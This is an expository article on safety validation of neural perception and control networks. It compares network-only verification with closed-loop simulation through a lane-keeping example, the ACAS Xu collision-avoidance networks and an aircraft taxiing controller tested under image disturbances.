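# Finding failures of safety-critical perception networks without closed-loop simulation

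## A perception network inside a control loop

A perception network is a neural network that uses sensor data, usually camera images, to estimate the scene or the vehicle's own position. Cars with automated driving functions use these networks to find lane markings, traffic lights and other road users, and researchers have built experimental ones that keep a taxiing aircraft on its runway. A bad enough estimate at the wrong moment can send the vehicle off the road or into a pedestrian, so engineers look for dangerous cases before the vehicle goes into service. One way is to analyse the network by itself, including its weights, internal activations and outputs for chosen images. The other is to run many simulations of a vehicle that uses the network and look for runs that end badly. The two methods can produce opposite results for the same network, mostly because when a network steers the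 vehicle, its output also determines which image it receives next.

### From one image to the next

*A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a typical automated driving system as a chain of four modules. Sensing collects data from cameras, radar and laser scanners. Perception extracts the lanes, the obstacles and the vehicle's location from that data, planning chooses a trajectory, and control converts the trajectory into steering and braking commands. Some systems replace the last three modules with one "end-to-end" network that maps sensor data directly to commands. The term "learned controller" covers both designs when a trained network's output determines how the vehicle moves, either directly or through a simple control law.

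*Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (Chakraborty and Bansal, 2022) includes an example in which a Cessna 208B taxis along a runway at 5 metres per second in the flight simulator X-Plane. The aircraft's task is to stay on the centreline.

1. A virtual camera on the right wing produces a colour image of 360 by 200 pixels.
2. A convolutional network, the standard type for images, takes the image and returns two numbers: the estimated sideways distance from the centreline, p̂, and the estimated error in heading, θ̂.
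3. A fixed control law sets the rate of turn to tan(−0.74p̂ − 0.44θ̂). The minus signs make the aircraft turn back towards the place where, on these estimates, the centreline lies.
4. The equations of motion carry the aircraft forward along its new heading.
5. The camera produces an image from the new position, and the loop begins again.

The control law has no access to the true position, so a wrong estimate in step 2 turns the aircraft the wrong way. The turn also changes the next image, possibly to a view that was rare in the training data.

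Closed-loop testing keeps this loop intact, so each output moves the vehicle and changes the next input. In open-loop testing, the network's outputs don't affect its inputs, as when it processes video recorded while a human drove. Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021), in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, call these "online" and "offline" testing and measure a different kind of result in each. Offline, they compute the average difference between a steering network's angles and the correct ones over a sequence of images. Online, the same network steers a car in a simulator, and they record the car's greatest distance from the lane centre, counting 1.5 m or more as a lane departure.

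The offline figure measures network error, whereas a lane departure is a system-level failure, in which the whole vehicle breaches a safety requirement. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) defines such requirements over a trajectory, the full sequence of states that the vehicle and its surroundings pass through. Its example is the rule that a test vehicle shall not collide with pedestrians. No single network output can satisfy or break that rule, because a collision also depends on where the pedestrians are and what the vehicle does next. Chakraborty and Bansal give the example of a fast drone, for which the same prediction error is far more dangerous beside a wall than in an empty hallway.

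### Two networks and one lane

A small example shows how far network error and system-level failure can come apart. It is an invention for illustration and describes no real system. A car has an offset of x metres from the lane centre, positive to the right, and leaves its lane when the offset exceeds 1.5 m on either side. At each step a network estimates x from the camera image, and the control law moves the car back by half of the estimate:

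next offset = x − 0.5 × (estimate of x)

With a perfect network the offset halves at every step and the car settles on the centre.

Network A's estimate is always 0.4 m too high, at x + 0.4, so the next offset is 0.5x − 0.2. The offset stops changing at x = −0.4. From any start inside the lane, the car's distance to that point halves at each step, so the car ends up driving 0.4 m left of centre, with 1.1 m to spare.

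Network B returns an estimate of −0.2x, which is slightly on the wrong side of the centre. The next offset is x + 0.1x = 1.1x, so the offset grows by 10% each step. Both cars in the table start 0.05 m right of centre.

| Step | Offset with network A (m) | Offset with network B (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 1 | −0.175 | 0.055 |
| 5 | −0.386 | 0.081 |
| 10 | −0.400 | 0.130 |
| 20 | −0.400 | 0.336 |
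| 35 | −0.400 | 1.405 |
| 36 | −0.400 | 1.546 |

With network B the car leaves its lane at step 36.

Suppose an engineer has no simulator and tests both networks on frames from a careful human driver, who never strays more than 0.05 m from the centre. Network A is wrong by 0.4 m on every frame. Network B estimates an offset of x as −0.2x, so its error is 1.2 times the offset, or at most 0.06 m on these frames. A tolerance of 0.1 m would reject A, which is safe, and accept B, which drives off the road. No other tolerance would fix this, because any value loose enough to accept A would also accept B.

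Testing on frames from the rest of the lane would solve half of this problem. More than a third of a metre from the centre, B's error is larger than A's, and at 1 m it reaches 1.2 m. But A's error is 0.4 m everywhere, and the engineer can't determine from the frames whether 0.4 m matters, because that depends on the lane. If the limit were 0.3 m instead of 1.5 m, the car with network A would leave the lane at the third step. A system can also fail when the network makes no error. If the control law multiplied a perfect estimate by 2.2 instead of 0.5, the car would swing from side to side, moving 20% further from the centre each time.

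Trained networks show the same pattern. In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) found that of two steering networks with similar offline error, one crashed in every trial while the other completed most. Real recordings also have weaknesses that the example leaves out. In *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025) point out that recorded driving is almost entirely uneventful, so an average over it can hide poor behaviour in the rare dangerous moments. The usual error measure also does not account for the surroundings, so wrong merges to the left and to the right can have the same error even when only one of those lanes has a car in it.

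### How errors compound

Network B fails because its small errors build on each other. Each one leaves the car in a slightly worse position, where the next error is larger. Researchers call this compounding and have studied it mostly in imitation learning, which trains a controller to copy an expert's recorded actions.

In the late 1980s, Pomerleau's *ALVINN* described a small network that steered a converted van along a 400-metre path through woodland at half a metre per second. Pomerleau warned that training on real roads would require examples of returning to the road centre after a mistake, as well as examples of accurate driving.

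Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, bound the expected number of mistakes. Suppose a controller picks a wrong action with probability ε at each step, as long as the vehicle stays in situations that the expert visited. If the steps were independent, the controller would make Tε mistakes on average over T steps. However, a first mistake can take the vehicle into situations absent from the training data, where the controller may get every remaining step wrong. That first mistake can occur at any of T steps and be followed by up to T more mistakes, so the expected number can be as high as T²ε. For an error rate of one in a thousand and 100 steps, that is 10 mistakes instead of 0.1.

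The bound describes a worst case, but Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) note in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that some problems do show quadratic growth. Their algorithm, DAgger, addresses this by closing the loop during training. The learned controller drives, the expert gives the right action for each situation the controller reaches, and DAgger retrains the controller on all the data collected so far. With DAgger, the expected loss from mistakes grows roughly in proportion to T if the expert could recover from a mistake within a few steps.

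Those counts apply to choices from a short list of actions. Steering is continuous, and the theoretical worst case for continuous actions is more severe. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) construct control problems for a smooth, deterministic controller that learns only from expert recordings. Its error in operation must exceed its error on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps, even though disturbances in those systems die away quickly on their own. This is again a worst case, not a forecast for any particular car, but network B's factor of 1.1 per step is also exponential growth. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that simple copying avoids the problem when the expert's data are sufficiently "spread" over the possible states. A driver who never leaves a strip 10 centimetres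 wide provides data with very little spread.

It also matters whether errors keep the same direction over time. Codevilla and colleagues reason that random, uncorrelated steering errors make the car wobble slightly around the right path, whereas a steady bias to one side eventually causes a crash. This holds when the steering error stays the same as the car drifts. Network A has a steady bias, but the car does not crash because the network's estimate still rises and falls with the true offset, so the controller corrects the drift.

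### One failing run and a failure region

The 36-step run with network B is a counterexample, a concrete run that violates the requirement. It proves that the system can fail but gives little information about how often or from where. A failure region describes where failures arise, as a set of inputs, scenes or vehicle states from which failure follows.

With network B, the starting offset grows by a factor of 1.1ⁿ after n steps, so the car leaves its lane within 20 steps if it starts more than about 0.22 m from the centre, and within 10 steps if it starts more than about 0.58 m away. Given enough time, every start except the exact centre ends in failure. With network A, no start inside the lane does. The set of all states from which a system under its controller ends in a failure state within a given time is called a backward reachable set. Chakraborty and Bansal compute an approximate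 one for the taxiing aircraft, defining failure as a distance of 10 m or more from the centreline.

Regions are seldom so clearly defined once other traffic, weather and chance are involved. *Identifying the Hazard Boundary of ML-enabled Autonomous Systems Using Cooperative Co-Evolutionary Search* (2023) treats danger as a joint property of the scenario and the network's behaviour, and warns against assuming that neighbouring combinations of the two share one outcome. It therefore searches for a boundary defined by the probability that a combination is safe. Many simulation methods search for individual failures instead of a region. According to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024), such searches tend to converge on one failure, such as the most likely or the most severe, and leave the rest unexplored.

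### Why engineers use each kind of analysis

Network-only analysis is any search for failures that uses the network and a set of inputs, but no model of the vehicle's motion and no simulator runs. Much of its appeal is that it takes little computing time. Ul Haq and colleagues report that one simulated scenario can take up to 20 to 30 minutes on a desktop computer, while a test on existing images only requires running the network on them. An engineer who has the weights can also compute gradients, which give the rate at which the estimate changes with each input value. An image from the taxiing camera holds 216,000 colour values, and gradients show which of them to alter to push the estimate furthest off. Finding these by trial and error would take very long.

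The weights also make it possible to prove properties of the network. A verification tool takes an input-output property, for instance that every image within a small brightness change of a given one yields nearly the same estimate, and either proves it or returns a counterexample. A proof can cover infinitely many images, which no number of test runs could. Corso and colleagues wrote in 2020 that networks with millions of parameters were generally too large for such proofs. Chakraborty and Bansal raise another obstacle, that most arrays of pixel values are not pictures of anything. The set of images that a real camera could produce is hard to write down, and a proof or counterexample outside that set has little relevance to the vehicle.

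Simulation-driven stress testing runs the whole system in a simulator while searching for conditions that make it fail. It tests the requirement directly and includes the inputs that result from the controller's own actions. For example, network B steers the car 1 m from the lane centre, a position that no careful driver would record. The search usually tries conditions that lower a score, such as the smallest distance to a collision in each run. In the lane example, the score could be the smallest remaining distance to the lane edge, which is 1.1 m for network A and falls below zero for network B at step 36. In their survey, Corso and colleagues separate three goals for such a search: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. They also explain that the number of candidate scenarios grows rapidly with the length of the run, because each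 scenario is a whole sequence of events, and that a search that finds no failure adds confidence but doesn't prove the system safe.

A test can account for the vehicle's motion without simulating it. In the lane example, the car always stays in its lane if every offset inside the lane leads to another offset inside it. This is true when, at each offset x in the lane, the network's estimate lies between 2x − 3 and 2x + 3, which can be checked one evaluation at a time. Network A meets this condition everywhere in the lane. Network B violates it near the edge. At 1.4 m, for example, the estimate must be at least −0.2 m, but B returns −0.28 m. Deriving the condition requires knowing the control law and how the car moves, which a test of the network alone leaves out. The condition is also stricter than safety requires, because a network that violates it only at offsets its car never reaches is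 still safe.

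## Proving properties of an aircraft collision-avoidance network

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Researchers have probably analysed an early neural-network version of it more thoroughly than any other learned controller, both one evaluation at a time and in closed loop. The networks take positions and speeds as inputs, not images, so they are not perception networks. But because they have so few inputs, both kinds of analysis can go much further than they can with camera images, and their findings are easier to compare.

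### From a lookup table to 45 networks

Large airliners carry a system that warns of impending collisions. A newer family, ACAS X, takes its advice from a table that engineers compute in advance by weighing the risk of a collision against the downside of unnecessary alerts. The table for ACAS Xu, the variant for unmanned aircraft, needs more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware, so its developers trained neural networks to reproduce it. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes the version that became a standard test case, which consists of 45 networks that together take up less than 3 megabytes.

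Each network takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the "intruder"), the intruder's direction and heading relative to the own aircraft's heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. Which network runs depends on the previous advisory, which has five options, and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, which has nine values from 0 to 100 seconds. The network scores five advisories, and the system issues the one with the lowest score. "Clear of conflict" means that no turn is necessary, while the others are weak left and right turns at 1.5 degrees per second and strong ones at 3 degrees per second. Each network has six hidden layers of 50 neurons and about 13,000 parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

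The developers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues thought these tests could not rule out faulty advisories, so they set out to prove properties of the networks instead.

### Splitting cases and tightening bounds

The neurons are rectified linear units, or ReLUs, a common type. Each one adds up the weighted values from the layer before it and outputs the sum if it is positive, or zero if it is not. For any given input, each neuron is therefore either active or inactive, and for any fixed combination of these states the network's output is a linear function of its inputs. Computers handle linear functions easily, but 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states. Katz and colleagues prove that checking properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every network.

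A verification tool combines the property's constraints on the inputs with the constraint that the output is wrong, then searches for an input that satisfies all of them. Such an input is a counterexample to the property. If the tool can rule out every case, it has proved the property.

Katz and colleagues use as an illustration a network with two hidden neurons, which is small enough to check by hand. The first neuron computes max(0, x), the second computes max(0, −x), and the output y is their sum. The property to prove is that y is at most 1 whenever x lies between −1 and 1, so the tool looks for an x in that range with y above 1.

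1. It starts with bounds. Each neuron's value lies between 0 and 1, so y is at most 2. This is too loose to prove anything, because it allows both neurons to reach 1 at the same time.
2. It then splits on the first neuron and assumes that it is active, which means that x is at least 0. The second neuron's sum, −x, can't be positive, so that neuron is inactive and needs no split of its own. The output is y = x, which is at most 1.
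3. In the remaining case the first neuron is inactive and x is at most 0. The output is y = −x, again at most 1.

The property holds, and the tool checked two cases instead of four. If the limit were 0.8 instead of 1, step 2 would produce a counterexample such as x = 0.9.

Reluplex, the tool by Katz and colleagues, delays splitting as long as it can. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints, by storing each neuron as two variables, the value before the ReLU and the value after it. These values may temporarily be inconsistent with the ReLU. Reluplex repairs the inconsistencies one by one and splits on a neuron only after five repairs. It also keeps tightening the bounds, and on the ACAS Xu networks, splitting about 10% of the neurons was often enough to fix the state of all the others. On eight simple queries with a four-hour limit, Reluplex solved each in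 at most 93 seconds, while the best of five general-purpose solvers solved three.

### What Reluplex proved

Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties. They checked some on nearly all the networks and others on only one, for a total of 171 checks.

| Property | Situation and requirement | Networks | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distant, much slower intruder: score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 45 | 41 proofs, 4 timeouts | 110 |
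| 2 | Same situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 36 | 1 proof, 35 counterexamples | 23 |
| 3 | Intruder close ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | 42 proofs | 7.8 |
| 4 | Intruder close ahead, flying away more slowly: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | 42 proofs | 3.5 |
| 5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left: strong right | 1 | Proof | 5.4 |
| 6 | Distant intruder: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proof | 50 |
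| 7 | Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Timeout | – |
| 8 | Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | Counterexample | 11 |
| 9 | Intruder near, after "weak right": strong left | 1 | Proof | 28 |
| 10 | Distant intruder, other network: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proof | 5.5 |

The total is 130 proofs, 36 counterexamples and 5 timeouts. Rounding error could invalidate the proofs, because Reluplex uses floating-point arithmetic for speed. Katz and colleagues monitored the error but did not guarantee that it was harmless.

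The time a proof takes depends largely on the size of the input set. Katz and colleagues also checked local robustness at five arbitrary points of one network, asking whether the advisory stays the same when each input changes by at most δ. At one of the points, the proof took 6 seconds for δ = 0.01 and about four hours for δ = 0.1.

A counterexample to a property is not necessarily dangerous. The 35 counterexamples to property 2 reflected a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory, which was acceptable behaviour. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) estimates how many inputs violate the property and finds that, for one of the networks, the share is at least 2.35% of the inputs the property covers, though these violations may be harmless. The counterexample to property 8 was more useful because it confirmed a disagreement with the original table that simulations had also shown.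 The developers planned to remove this disagreement by retraining.

A proof also doesn't imply safety. Property 3 covers only intruders that are 1,500 to 1,800 feet ahead and flying almost straight at the own aircraft, with both aircraft flying at 960 feet per second or more. They approach each other at 1,940 feet per second at least, so they meet in less than a second. Even a strong turn moves the aircraft only about 22 feet sideways in that time, and aviation engineers count anything closer than 500 feet at the same altitude as a near mid-air collision. For two aircraft at the same altitude, the proof therefore shows that the network advises a turn when it is too late to prevent a near mid-air collision.

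### Verification tools in 2026

Current tools are far faster. Researchers have compared them every year since 2020 at the VNN-COMP competition, where each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports results for 13 tools. The ACAS Xu set has 186 instances, because it applies properties 1 to 4 to all 45 networks. Three tools solved all 186 within the limit of 116 seconds per instance, proving the property in 139 and finding a counterexample in 47. The set includes property 7 and the four networks on which Reluplex ran out of time.

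The best tools get their speed from better bounds and from graphics processors. They compute straight lines that enclose each neuron's value, rather than a fixed range, and carry these lines through the network. In the two-neuron example, where x lies between −1 and 1, the first neuron never exceeds (1 + x)/2 and the second never exceeds (1 − x)/2. These two bounds add up to 1, which proves the property without any split. When the lines are too loose, the tool splits a neuron or the input range in two and computes new bounds for each part, processing many parts in parallel.

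The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track. The table gives the largest share of instances that any one tool solved in each of the selected benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Instances | Solved by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 100% |
| MetaRoom (indoor objects, moving camera) | 0.5–7.4 million | 5,376 | 100 | 99% |
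| TinyImageNet (small photographs) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 89% |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 80% |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 45 | 80% |
| VGG-16 (large photographs) | 138 million | about 150,000 | 18 | 100% |

Such proofs are therefore now possible for networks with millions of parameters, which Corso and colleagues judged too large in 2020. The properties are still narrow, though. Most of the image benchmarks test local robustness to very small changes. In MetaRoom, for example, the camera moves by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre, and some of the VGG-16 instances change a single pixel. On the traffic signs, the best tool solved 36 instances, all by finding counterexamples, and no tool proved any property. Researchers have also applied Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, to a network that processes runway images.

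A tool's answer can also be wrong. Ladner and colleagues list 94 incorrect or unsupported results for the fourth-placed tool and one for the winner. Under the competition's rules, a claimed proof counts as correct unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. On a benchmark of small vision transformers, one tool claimed proofs for all 200 instances, while the next best reached 123. No other tool found a counterexample, but this only weakly supports the claims because the benchmark's designers had removed most instances with easy counterexamples. The organisers eventually want tools to supply proofs that another program can check.

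### Searching backwards from a collision

Each of these results concerns a single evaluation of one network. Whether two aircraft collide depends on a minute or more of successive advisories, often from several of the 45 networks, and on how the aircraft moves in response. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the closed loop under assumptions that favour the system: perfect sensors, an own aircraft that carries out each turn exactly and immediately, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. A real system must handle much harder conditions, so it should at least be safe under these.

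A run starts with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles) apart, which is outside the networks' operating range. It ends in failure if they come within 500 feet of each other at the same altitude, a near mid-air collision that Bak and Tran treat as a collision. There are enormously many possible starts, and almost none lead to a collision, so Bak and Tran work backwards from the collisions. They also simplify the system by rounding the aircraft's relative position, heading and speeds to a grid before each evaluation, so that a network can receive only a finite number of inputs.

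1. They divide the collision states into small partitions. The first attempt used steps of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees. This gives 4 cells for the own aircraft's position, 11 for its speed, 12 for the intruder's speed and 240 for the heading. Each combination can occur with five last advisories and two kinds of flight, one at equal altitude and one in which the vertical separation is shrinking. The product is 1,267,200 partitions.
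2. For each partition they compute all the states in which the aircraft could have been one second earlier if the own aircraft was following the given advisory. The turn rate is constant during that second, so the equations of motion are linear and can run backwards without any approximation.
3. They run the networks on every rounded state in this earlier set and keep the states where the output matches the advisory from step 2. From the other states the aircraft would have gone somewhere else.
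4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 on what is left. If nothing is left, no run of the rounded system can end in that partition. If a remaining state is more than 60,760 feet away, the steps form a complete path from a valid start to a collision.

The search uses only the networks' outputs, so it needs no case splits on neurons and would work for other types of network too. However, its result applies to the rounded system, and the original networks receive slightly different inputs. Bak and Tran therefore replay each collision path from its start with the original networks. If the aircraft pass safely, Bak and Tran refine the grid and search again. They prove that this procedure ends by either proving the rounded system safe or finding a collision that occurs with the original networks.

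### The collisions

The first search usually found a collision in less than a minute on a server with 128 virtual processors, and the replay confirmed that the original networks failed too.

In one run, the own aircraft is flying at 140 feet per second when an intruder approaches from the front left at 1,113 feet per second. The networks output a right-turn advisory as soon as the intruder comes into range. The own aircraft is too slow for the turn to work, and 58 seconds after the start the two aircraft are 309 feet apart. Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range or an additional advisory that forbids turning might help.

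In a more worrying run, the intruder comes from behind at 1,100 feet per second, while the own aircraft, at 114 feet per second, is already moving away from the intruder's path. With the positions and speeds that Bak and Tran list, the aircraft would pass more than 4,000 feet apart if neither turned. But seven seconds into the run, the advisory changes from "clear of conflict" to "weak right". The own aircraft then turns for almost a minute, back into the intruder's path, and the system causes a collision when the distance falls to 254 feet.

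None of the ten properties could have revealed this, because no moment of the tail chase lies inside any of their input sets. Properties 1 to 4 apply only if the own aircraft is flying at 980 feet per second or more, properties 5 and 6 only if the intruder is heading in almost exactly the opposite direction, and properties 7 to 10 only to networks that are not used when the aircraft are at the same altitude. More properties would have covered more moments, but whoever wrote them would have had to know the right advisory at each one. A weak right turn with the intruder ten miles behind is not obviously a mistake, but the advisories that follow make it one.

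In a third case, the fault may lie in how the networks receive the intruder's direction. They take it as an angle between −180 and 180 degrees, so an intruder directly behind can appear at either end of the scale. In a 159-second run, the angle jumps from one end to the other a few seconds before the collision, and the advisory changes at the same step from weak left to strong right. Bak and Tran consider this jump a strong candidate for the cause. A verification tool could check for such faults by comparing a network's outputs at the two ends of the scale. But Ladner and colleagues note that, before its 2026 version, the competition's standard format could not express properties that involve two evaluations of the same network.

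### A proof for fast aircraft

Many of the collisions involved a slow own aircraft and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran tried to prove safety only for a fast own aircraft. They succeeded for speeds of 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. Using a finer grid of 250 feet and 50 feet per second, the search covered 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes and found no path to a collision. The system is unsafe just below this speed range. At 964 feet per second, with the vertical separation shrinking, the aircraft come within 498.5 feet of each other under the original networks, barely inside the limit.

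The proof holds only for the rounded system. The original networks could still produce a collision at these speeds, since their inputs differ slightly from the rounded ones. An operator could close this gap by building the rounding into the aircraft, though this would make the advice slightly less precise. Bak and Tran point out that the system would then behave like a large lookup table, which may appeal to certification authorities. They also check for collisions only once per second. Two fast aircraft flying head-on approach each other at up to 2,400 feet per second, so they can cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone between checks. Bak and Tran mention known methods for extending the analysis to continuous time but do not apply them.

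Even so, Bak and Tran know of no earlier proof that these networks are safe when all the operating conditions vary, although their proof lets the own aircraft's speed vary only within that narrow range. An earlier analysis of a simpler system, with smaller networks and both speeds fixed, worked forwards from the starting states and took 227 processor-hours. With the speeds fixed at the same values, the backward search proved the larger networks safe, again in rounded form, in 60.6 seconds on 128 processors. Forward methods of this kind also overestimate which states the aircraft can reach, so a collision they find may not be possible.

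Other researchers have combined verification tools with a model of the motion. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) considers a vertical collision-avoidance system for which earlier work had proved a set of manoeuvres safe. If a tool can show that the network's advice always falls within that set, the system is safe for unlimited time. This resembles the lane example's condition that every offset inside the lane must lead to another one inside it. The motion is analysed once, in advance, so the tool only has to check a property of single evaluations of the network. VNN-COMP 2026 included 12 similar instances, in which the benchmark's designers had built the equations of motion into the network. The systems had between two and six state variables, and three tools solved all 12 instances.

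### What random simulation found

Bak and Tran also tested how well plain simulation would have found collisions. Under the same ideal assumptions, they ran 100 batches of 1.5 million simulations at equal altitude and another 100 batches with shrinking vertical separation, starting each simulation from a uniformly random state. At equal altitude, a batch contained 17.07 collisions on average, or about one in 88,000 runs. With vertical motion, the average was 0.07, or about seven collisions in 150 million runs. Collisions are rarer with vertical motion because the aircraft have to be close to each other at the moment they reach the same altitude.

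| Most extreme speed in any collision | Random simulation | Backward search |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest own aircraft, equal altitude | 452 ft/s | 882 ft/s |
| Slowest intruder, equal altitude | 928 ft/s | 390 ft/s |
| Fastest own aircraft, with vertical motion | 343 ft/s | 964 ft/s |

Simulation did find the basic problem. A single batch at equal altitude would have shown several collisions, more than all the single-evaluation proofs had revealed. Aircraft faster than 452 feet per second are also unsafe, but 150 million runs produced no collision above that speed, so an engineer could easily have concluded that they were safe. With vertical motion, a single batch would most likely have contained no collisions.

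Uniform random sampling is a weak method to compare against, however. Bak and Tran did not test a guided search, which would steer its runs towards small distances between the aircraft, so their results don't establish how many of the extreme cases such a search would have found. They also don't estimate how often these cases would occur in real traffic. The developers simulated 1.5 million encounters from a statistical model of how aircraft actually fly, with errors in sensing and control, and found a collision probability of about 1 in 10,000. That figure is more relevant to overall risk, but it doesn't separate collisions caused by those errors from collisions caused by the networks alone. Developers usually judge such systems by comparing the number of collisions with and without them, and a system can do well on that measure while still steering some aircraft into collisions, as in the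 tail chase.

The backward search is possible because the networks take only a handful of numbers as input. An image from the taxiing aircraft's camera has 216,000 colour values, which would allow 2²¹⁶⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs even if each value were rounded to one of two levels. Chakraborty and Bansal avoid searching over images by working backwards over the aircraft's position and heading, using a simulator to generate the image for each state.

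## An aircraft taxiing network under image disturbances

In *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020) built a taxiing network with a much smaller input than Chakraborty and Bansal's and tested it by combining both kinds of analysis. They used a verification tool to find small changes to single images that shifted the network's output as far as possible. They then searched in the flight simulator X-Plane for a sequence of such changes that would take the aircraft off the taxiway.

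### A controller with 128 inputs

The simulated Cessna again taxis at 5 metres per second, and its wing camera takes one picture per second. Before the network receives each picture, software crops out the sky and the aircraft's nose and converts the rest to a greyscale image of 128 by 256 pixels. It then divides this image into 128 square boxes and averages the 16 brightest pixels in each, which leaves an image of 8 by 16 pixels with brightness values from 0 to 1. Finally, it shifts all the values so that their average is 0.5, which helps the network cope with changes in lighting.

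The network has 32 ReLUs, compared with 300 in each ACAS Xu network. It estimates the distance from the centreline, d, in metres and the heading error, θ, in degrees. The control law converts these into a rudder command:

rudder = 0.015d + 0.008θ

Because the law is linear, Julian and colleagues could merge it into the network's last layer. The resulting controller has 128 inputs and one output, and a higher output steers the aircraft further to the left.

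They first ran 400 simulations without disturbances, 100 in each of four cloud conditions, set at random times between 9 am and 3 pm. The aircraft started up to 5 m from the centreline and up to 20 degrees off course. After 20 seconds it was 0.29 m from the centreline on average and about 1 m away in the worst run, and its heading error was below 2 degrees in every run. These simulations did not test how the controller would handle images altered by the skid marks, puddles and spots of paint found on real taxiways.

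### What robustness checks leave open

The usual network-only test for this is local robustness. For any disturbance x̃ of at most δ per pixel, the output of the network f on an image x must change by less than ε:

|f(x + x̃) − f(x)| < ε

Wu, Ozdemir and colleagues (2020), in *Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks*, ran 200 checks of this type on two related taxiing networks. They let each pixel change by 0.004 to 0.016, about one to four steps on the usual 255-step brightness scale, and tested whether the networks could overestimate the distance by 3 m or by 9 m. With an hour per check, the best configuration of the verification tool Marabou proved this impossible in 149 cases, found a counterexample in 35 and left 16 unresolved. These proportions are a poor measure of the networks' quality, because Wu and colleagues chose limits that would produce a mixture of answers.

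As in the lane example, what these answers mean for the vehicle depends on the closed loop. An error of 9 m on one image affects the steering for only one second, and the estimate from the next image may correct it. Julian and colleagues likewise note that robustness checks alone can't determine how large a disturbance δ the system can safely tolerate.

### From single images to sequences

Julian and colleagues searched over whole sequences using adaptive stress testing, which *Adaptive Stress Testing* presents as a framework for finding the most likely path to a failure in simulation. The method uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns which ones earn the most reward. Here the program controls the disturbances rather than the vehicle, and its reward is highest when the vehicle fails under disturbances that are as likely as possible.

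Earlier applications had only a few quantities to vary. An image has 128, and the number of possible disturbances grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Julian and colleagues therefore left the pixels to Marabou. One second of a test run has four steps:

1. X-Plane renders a picture, and the software shrinks it to 8 by 16 pixels.
2. The search picks a value of δ, such as 0.035 or −0.035. Its size limits how much each pixel may change, and its sign determines whether the disturbance should raise the output or lower it.
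3. Marabou finds the disturbance within this limit that moves the output furthest in the chosen direction.
4. The network processes the disturbed image, and the aircraft moves under the resulting rudder command.

Step 3 takes several queries because each one can only determine whether the output can change by a given ε. Suppose the largest possible change lies between 0 and 0.11. Ten parallel queries test 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 0.10. If Marabou finds a disturbance for 0.04 but proves that none exists for 0.05, the next ten queries divide the interval between them. Julian and colleagues stopped once the interval was no wider than 0.003, which corresponds to an error of 0.2 m in the estimated distance.

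The reward for each step depends on the state of the simulation:

- If the aircraft is more than 10 m from the centreline, the run counts as a failure and the reward is 0.
- If the run is still going, the reward is log p(a), the logarithm of the likelihood of the disturbance a.
- If the run ends without a failure, after 200 m of taxiway, the reward is −α − β × Dist, where Dist measures how far the aircraft was from failing.

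The constants α and β are very large, so the program first learns to cause any failure and then searches for more likely ones. Julian and colleagues assume that the disturbances on successive images are independent, so the sum of their log-likelihoods is the log-likelihood of the whole sequence. They also assume that p(a) depends only on δ and follows a normal distribution with mean zero, so small disturbances are more likely than large ones.

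They tried two search methods. Monte Carlo tree search builds a tree of possible sequences from one starting position near the centreline, and expands the branches that have produced high rewards or that it has rarely tried. This took one to six hours. Deep Q-learning trains a second neural network to predict the eventual reward of each disturbance in each situation. Training took 24 to 36 hours, but the trained network can be used from any starting position.

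### Turning right to leave on the left

The "choices" in the table are the number of values δ can take for each image, evenly spaced from the negative limit to the positive limit. With two choices, every disturbance has the maximum size.

| Search | Choices | Limit on δ | Images until failure | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 2 | 0.020 | No failure found | – |
| Tree search | 2 | 0.027 | No failure found | – |
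| Tree search | 2 | 0.028 | 26 | −125.8 |
| Tree search | 2 | 0.029 | 24 | −123.0 |
| Tree search | 2 | 0.035 | 21 | −147.9 |
| Tree search | 2 | 0.040 | 11 | −98.1 |
| Tree search | 3 | 0.035 | 35 | −215.9 |
| Tree search | 4 | 0.035 | 35 | −213.9 |
| Tree search | 6 | 0.035 | 46 | −249.5 |
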